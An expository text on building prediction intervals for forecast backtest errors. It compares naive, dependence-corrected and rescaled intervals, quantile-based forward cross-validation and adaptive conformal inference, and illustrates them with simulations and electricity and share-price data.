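Xu and colleagues forecast with a Lasso regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They fitted it to the last 40 steps and took its average error over the next 20 as the target. Because the data were artificial, they could generate those 20 steps and compute the actual error. They repeated this 500 times, which also gave them a close estimate of the expected test error.

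The naive 90% interval, computed from the first 1,000 steps of each series, is the mean round error plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. Its coverage, the share of repetitions in which it contains its target, should have been 90%. It contained the expected test error in 78.0% of the repetitions and the next-window error in only 12.8%.

### Why dependence is the smaller problem

The intervals covered the expected test error too rarely because the rounds were dependent, which made their mean vary more than the naive formula implies. If the mean is normally distributed, coverage of 78% instead of 90% implies that the true standard error was about 1.34 times the naive one.

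This can't explain the 12.8%, because an interval 1.34 times as wide would still have contained the next-window error only about 17% of the time. The larger problem is that the naive interval measures the uncertainty of an average, while the next-window error is a single outcome.

Suppose that round errors are independent with standard deviation σ. The mean of K rounds has a standard deviation of σ/√K, which shrinks as the backtest grows. The next error still varies by σ around the expected error, however long the backtest was. The difference between the next error and the mean of the past ones therefore has a variance of σ² + σ²/K, and the two 90% intervals have these half-widths:

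Interval for the expected error: 1.645 × σ/√K

Interval for the next error: 1.645 × σ × √(1 + 1/K)

The second is √(K + 1) times as wide as the first. If 100 rounds have a mean error of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the naive interval runs from 9.7 to 10.3, but 90% of future errors will fall between about 6.7 and 13.3. The table shows how the naive interval performs if the errors are also normally distributed and σ is known:

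| Rounds | Half-width of the naive interval | Half-width needed for the next error | Share of next errors inside the naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74σ | 1.80σ | 50% |
| 10 | 0.52σ | 1.73σ | 38% |
| 25 | 0.33σ | 1.68σ | 25% |
| 100 | 0.16σ | 1.65σ | 13% |
| 400 | 0.08σ | 1.65σ | 7% |

A longer backtest makes the naive interval a worse guide to the next error, although it makes the estimate of the average better.

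*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, shows the same gap in a worked example. Over 100 independently simulated studies, a model's accuracy had a mean of 0.753 and a standard deviation of 0.060. The standard error is 0.006, so the 95% interval for the mean runs from 0.741 to 0.765. If the accuracies are roughly normal, 95% of single studies would fall between about 0.64 and 0.87. The guide warns that the interval for the mean is only descriptive when computed from cross-validation folds, because the folds share training data.

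Researchers still publish such intervals for backtests. *When Prices Double in a Week* (2026), a study of vegetable prices, uses five rounds with expanding windows and reports the mean plus or minus t × SD/√5, where t is 2.78 for a 95% interval. This interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on each side of the mean, but a 95% interval for the next round's score would need to extend about 3.04. Even if the scores were independent and normally distributed, the published interval would contain the next score only about 68% of the time. The study also cut off any upper limit above 1 for R², the share of variance explained, which cannot exceed 1. This suggests a symmetric interval was a poor fit for that measure.

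### Correcting for dependence

Xu and colleagues first tried to repair the naive interval by adding the estimated covariances between rounds, as in the variance formula for dependent rounds. They included only rounds up to a chosen distance apart, because covariance estimates for more distant rounds are unreliable. They proved that the interval's coverage of the expected test error approaches the intended level as the number of rounds grows, if the rounds are stationary and those farther apart than the chosen distance are independent.

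They tested it with two kinds of noise and two lengths of test window. The rough noise is the one described above. In the smooth noise, each value also contains a weighted sum of the previous 20 shocks, so it changes more gradually. The training window again had 40 steps, and the table shows the results of 500 repetitions:

| Noise | Test window | Coverage of the expected error: naive | Coverage of the expected error: corrected | Length: naive | Length: corrected |
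|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 5 steps | 76.4% | 84.2% | 0.211 | 0.273 |
| Smooth | 5 steps | 55.0% | 83.8% | 0.287 | 0.572 |
| Rough | 20 steps | 77.4% | 86.4% | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Smooth | 20 steps | 72.4% | 85.6% | 0.492 | 0.660 |

The correction helped most with smooth noise and short windows, where neighbouring rounds were most alike and the corrected interval was twice as long as the naive one. Its coverage was still about four to six percentage points below 90%. Estimated covariances tend to be too small, as explained for the Diebold-Mariano test.

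The intervals were also too low more often than too high. In the first row, the expected error lay above the naive interval in 18.8% of repetitions and below it in 4.8%. Round errors are skewed, with many moderate values and a few very large ones. A backtest that happens to contain few rounds with very large errors has a low mean and a low standard deviation, so its interval is both too low and too narrow.

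Later work has not removed the shortfall in coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) builds intervals for the expected scores of several forecasters with a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive scores to preserve their dependence. In its simulations, these intervals covered the expected scores less often than intended in finite samples when the scores were autocorrelated. The paper recommends Bonferroni bands, which split the allowed miss rate among the forecasters. These bands are wider than necessary in long samples, but in short samples the extra width makes up for some of the missing coverage.

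The problem also arises with independent data, because cross-validation folds share training data. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) cites Bengio and Grandvalet's 2004 proof that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

With several series, a forecaster can resample whole series as one way to account for the dependence within each. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests its method at four overlapping origins in each of nine series. It reports an interval that treats the 36 origins as independent, which it calls too narrow. It also reports an interval that resamples the series first and then the origins within them, which it calls rough because there are only nine series. Its main evidence is a test on the nine series averages.

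Allowing for dependence between rounds can narrow the interval. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) scores monthly forecasts of which investment factors will do best, using the correlation between predicted and actual rankings. Over 36 months, neighbouring scores had a correlation of −0.14, so good months tended slightly to follow bad ones and their errors partly cancelled in the mean. The interval ran from −0.023 to 0.282 assuming independence, and from 0.013 to 0.268, which excludes zero, using blocks of three months. The study rightly did not treat this as proof of skill, since a correlation estimated from 36 months is uncertain and a separate test gave a p-value of 0.11.

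### Rescaling the interval to fit one outcome

The covariance correction does little for the next-window error, because it still describes an average. The simple remedy is to stop dividing by √K and use the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations of the round errors. The table compares this rescaled interval with the others in the same simulations. QFCV is a method based on quantiles:

| Noise | Test window | Coverage of the next error: naive | Corrected for dependence | Rescaled | QFCV | Length: rescaled | Length: QFCV |
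|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 5 steps | 6.6% | 8.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% | 5.13 | 4.69 |
| Smooth | 5 steps | 5.6% | 11.0% | 92.8% | 90.2% | 6.99 | 4.59 |
| Rough | 20 steps | 11.0% | 13.8% | 91.2% | 87.6% | 2.91 | 2.75 |
| Smooth | 20 steps | 12.0% | 16.0% | 94.4% | 90.8% | 5.99 | 5.12 |

The rescaled interval is √K times as long as the naive one, so the ratio of their lengths gives the number of rounds, K. In the first row the ratio is 5.13/0.211, or about 24, which implies about 590 rounds. With that many independent, normally distributed errors, the naive interval would contain the next error about 5% of the time, close to the 6.6% in the simulation. In the third row the ratio implies about 150 rounds and 11% coverage, which is the coverage Xu and colleagues found. Nearly all of the naive interval's undercoverage therefore comes from measuring the wrong quantity.

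The rescaled interval has roughly the right coverage overall, but it relies on the round errors having a bell-shaped distribution. An average error over five steps cannot fall below zero and is occasionally very large, so its distribution has a long upper tail. In the first row, the next error was above the interval in 7.8% of repetitions and never below it, when each should have happened in 5%. If a forecaster planned reserves using the upper limit, errors would exceed it about 1.5 times as often as intended. Longer test windows make the distribution more bell-shaped because they average over more steps, but even with windows of 20 steps, most of the misses were above the interval.

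### Predicting the next error from the latest one

Xu and colleagues recommend a method that does not assume any particular shape for the errors. They call it quantile-based forward cross-validation, or QFCV. It also uses the fact that a method which has just done badly may be more likely to do badly again. With a training window of 40 steps and a test window of 20, it works as follows:

1. Fit the model to 40 consecutive observations and measure its error on the next 20. This is the validation error.
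2. Refit the model to the 40 observations that end with the validation window, and measure its error on the 20 after that. This is the test error.
3. Move all the windows forward and repeat, to collect many pairs of validation and test errors.
4. Draw two lines through the pairs, one with about 5% of the test errors below it and one with about 5% above it.
5. At the end of the series, compute the validation error on the last 20 observations and read the two limits for the next test error off the lines.

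The lines come from quantile regression. The upper line minimizes the weighted sum of its distances from the test errors, where errors above the line have weight 0.95 and errors below it have weight 0.05. Because errors above the line have 19 times the weight, about one error lies above it for every 19 below.

Suppose the lower line is 0.5 + 0.2v and the upper line is 2 + 1.5v, where v is the validation error. If the latest validation error is 2, the interval for the next error runs from 0.9 to 5. If it is 4, the interval runs from 1.3 to 8. When validation errors don't help predict the next error, the lines are flat, and the interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile of the past errors.

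The gain therefore depends on how persistent the errors are. With smooth noise and five-step windows, QFCV intervals were about a third shorter than the rescaled ones and still covered 90.2%. With rough noise, they were only 5–9% shorter. Xu and colleagues also used the pairs to predict the next error. With smooth noise and five-step windows, the mean squared error of this prediction was 3.30, against 5.24 for the plain mean of past rounds. With rough noise and the same windows, the two mean squared errors were equal.

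The proof that QFCV reaches its intended coverage applies to long, stationary series. In the simulations, coverage came close to 90% once the series had more than about 1,000 observations. Giving the regression all 20 individual validation errors instead of their average made coverage worse, because there were too many coefficients to estimate.

Short series are a serious limitation because they give few pairs. Each pair needs 80 consecutive observations, so a series of 1,000 gives 921 pairs if the windows move one step at a time, but these overlap heavily. A step of 20 gives 47 pairs, with only two or three beyond each line. The 60-month example, with 36 months of training and six-month test windows, would give only three pairs at a step of six months.

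### Adjusting the interval as the series changes

If errors grow over time, quantiles of past errors are too low for future ones. Xu and colleagues therefore combined QFCV with adaptive conformal inference, which widens or narrows the interval according to how often recent intervals contained the error. The forecaster issues an interval for each new window and checks it against the error when the window ends.

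With a target of 90% and the step size of 0.01 that Xu and colleagues used, the rule starts with an allowed miss rate of 10%. After a miss, the forecaster lowers the allowed rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens later intervals. After a hit, the forecaster raises it by 0.1 points. The allowed rate settles only when there are nine hits for every miss, which is 90% coverage. The forecaster can use only windows that have already ended, so the adjustment lags by the length of the test window.

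Xu and colleagues proved that the share of windows covered approaches 90% in the long run for any series, stationary or not. The proof assumes that the interval becomes infinitely wide when the allowed miss rate falls far enough and empty when it rises far enough. The result holds for almost any starting interval, including the naive one.

Such a general guarantee is also weak, because it concerns only the average over time. An interval that contains every error for nine months and none in the tenth has 90% coverage. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) therefore also measures coverage over short stretches and reports how far it typically differs from the target. Wang and Girolimetto applied several adaptive methods to electricity price forecasts for five Australian regions. Overall coverage was generally close to its target, but coverage over shorter periods varied between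 methods and horizons.

The adjustment can also be slow. If the allowed rate starts at 10%, it takes 12 misses in a row to fall below zero, at which point the interval becomes unlimited. A larger step size would react faster but make the intervals fluctuate more in quiet periods. Starting from QFCV helps because a large validation error widens the next interval at once.

### Electricity prices and share prices

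Xu and colleagues tested both versions on French electricity prices, with data from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022). The series has 35,064 hourly prices from 2016 to 2019. They used linear regression to forecast the next 24 hours of prices from the previous day's prices, the prices a week earlier, the day of the week and the official consumption forecast. Each training window held the latest 210 days, and the origin moved one day at a time.

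The daily errors had large spikes of varying size, so they did not look stationary. Ordinary QFCV still covered more than the intended 90%. The pairs used to fit the lines included past spikes, which made the intervals wide even on the many days without a spike. The adaptive version brought coverage down to 90%.

The opposite happened with share prices. Xu and colleagues forecast the volatility of four shares over the next seven business days, using prices from January 2005 to July 2023 and a training window of 1,000 business days. Coverage with ordinary QFCV was only about 85% for Nvidia, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version reached about 90% for all four shares.

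The electricity data and the share data show that when a series changes, intervals based on past errors can be too wide if errors were larger in the past than they are now, and too narrow if errors are growing. Xu and colleagues also simulated a series whose noise grew steadily, and the ordinary version's coverage was slightly too low, as expected.

### A check with the smallest and largest errors

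Many backtests have too few rounds for quantile regression. A forecaster with five rounds can still use the smallest and largest errors as an interval for the next round's error, and calculate how reliable that interval is.

Suppose that the K past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the K + 1 values is equally likely. Independent errors from one distribution meet this condition, whatever the shape of the distribution. If there are no ties, the next error is the largest of the K + 1 with probability 1/(K + 1), and the smallest with the same probability. It therefore falls between the past minimum and maximum with probability

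1 − 2/(K + 1) = (K − 1)/(K + 1)

The chance that the next error falls between the smallest and largest of K past errors is (K − 1)/(K + 1), which is 67% for five rounds and 90% for 19. The chance that it falls below the past maximum is K/(K + 1), so a forecaster concerned only about large errors needs nine rounds for 90% and 19 for 95%.

Conformal prediction is based on the same reasoning. Wang and Girolimetto's software gives each of K past errors a weight of 1/(K + 1) and assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1) to infinity, to allow for a next error larger than any seen so far. With only ten past errors, no finite 95% upper limit is valid.

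With more rounds, the forecaster can leave out the smallest and largest errors, so the interval depends less on any one unusual round. The range from the second smallest to the second largest of 39 errors also covers 90%.

Round errors in a backtest are often not exchangeable. Wang and Girolimetto list temporal dependence, changes in the distribution and repeated refitting as possible reasons. Stationary errors can fail the condition too, because with autocorrelation the next error is more likely to resemble the last one than the first. The last column of this table shows an extreme case, in which the round errors follow a random walk with symmetric steps:

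| Past rounds | Next error inside the past range, exchangeable | Next error inside the past range, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 67% | 51% |
| 10 | 82% | 65% |
| 19 | 90% | 74% |
| 39 | 95% | 82% |

If the errors rise steadily, the next one is always above the past maximum and the coverage is zero.

The M5 scores allow a small test on real data. The range of a model's first four scores should contain its fifth and final score 60% of the time. It did for the recursive model, the middle-out model and the team that finished fourth. The non-recursive model's final score of 0.510 fell just below its previous minimum of 0.515. Three out of four is consistent with 60%, but all four models were scored on the same windows, so these are not independent trials.

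Forecasters can run the same test on their own backtests. With 30 rounds, they can count how many errors from the sixth round onwards lie within the range of the five before them. A share far below 67% suggests that the errors are drifting or strongly autocorrelated, and that an interval from past rounds will be too narrow.

### Why expanding windows blur the target

With a sliding window and a stationary series, every round trains a model on the same amount of data, so the round errors all come from one distribution and their mean estimates the expected error of a model trained on that much data. With an expanding window, each round trains on a different amount of data, so the mean does not estimate the expected error of any model the forecaster plans to use.

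A forecast that repeats the average of all past values has an expected squared error of 1 + 1/t when it is trained on t observations and the noise variance is 1. Four rounds that train on 20, 40, 60 and 80 observations have expected errors of 1.050, 1.025, 1.017 and 1.013. Their mean is 1.026, which is the expected error of a model trained on about 38 observations. The forecaster will use 100 observations, which gives an expected error of 1.010. The difference between 1.026 and 1.010 is small, but it is larger for models with many coefficients.

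Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that if the series is stationary and more data never make a method worse, the overstatement of error is at most the error with the shortest training window minus the error with all the data. Li adds that the overstatement favours simple models in comparisons, because complex models gain more from the data that the early rounds lack.

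Xu and colleagues also ran QFCV with expanding windows. Its theory does not apply there, because the errors from different rounds have different distributions even if the series is stationary. If the model's coefficients stabilize as the data grow, though, the errors from later rounds have nearly the same distribution. In the simulations, coverage was still about 90% when the regression used few predictors. A forecaster with expanding windows can get closer to a clear target by computing the interval from only the later rounds, but this leaves fewer rounds. The adaptive version keeps its long-run guarantee, which does not require the rounds to have the same distribution.

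### Changes without precedent

Every interval described here uses past errors as a sample of future ones. Suppose two futures are possible given the same data up to today, and the next error will be 2 in one and 10 in the other. The backtest is identical in both, so any estimate of the next error computed from it is identical too, and must miss by at least 4 in one of them.

Li proves a similar result for the parts of a series that no test window covered. In the 60-month example, the test windows leave out 36 months, or 60%. Suppose two explanations fit the backtest equally well but imply average errors for the method over those 36 months that differ by 5. The method's average error over all 60 months then differs by 0.6 × 5 = 3 between the two explanations, so any estimate of it is wrong by at least 1.5 under one of them.

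*Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (2026) uses a benchmark that repeats the last price and scores it on three successive half-year windows. The benchmark's RMSE was 2.000 in the second half of 2024, 2.006 in the first half of 2025 and 3.007 in the second half of 2025. After the first two windows, an analyst could have mistaken the small spread for proof of stability. The minimum-maximum rule would at least have given a warning, since with two rounds the next error should fall outside the past range two-thirds of the time, but it doesn't indicate how far outside.

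French electricity prices changed just as abruptly after the period that Xu and colleagues studied. In *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024) forecast ranges for the prices themselves, using models fitted to data from 2016 to 2018, tuned on 2019 and tested on 2020 and 2021. From September 2021, prices rose sharply and became much more variable. Gas, coal and oil prices became more important as predictors, and forecast demand net of renewable output became less important. None of the standard methods for forecasting ranges reached its target coverage after that date.

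Refitting on a sliding window widened the ranges, but not enough. Adaptive adjustments, especially a weighted combination of several adjusted forecasts, improved the results considerably, even in late 2021. These corrections were based on the first misses, so they could not have protected anyone relying on the forecasts in the first days of the change.
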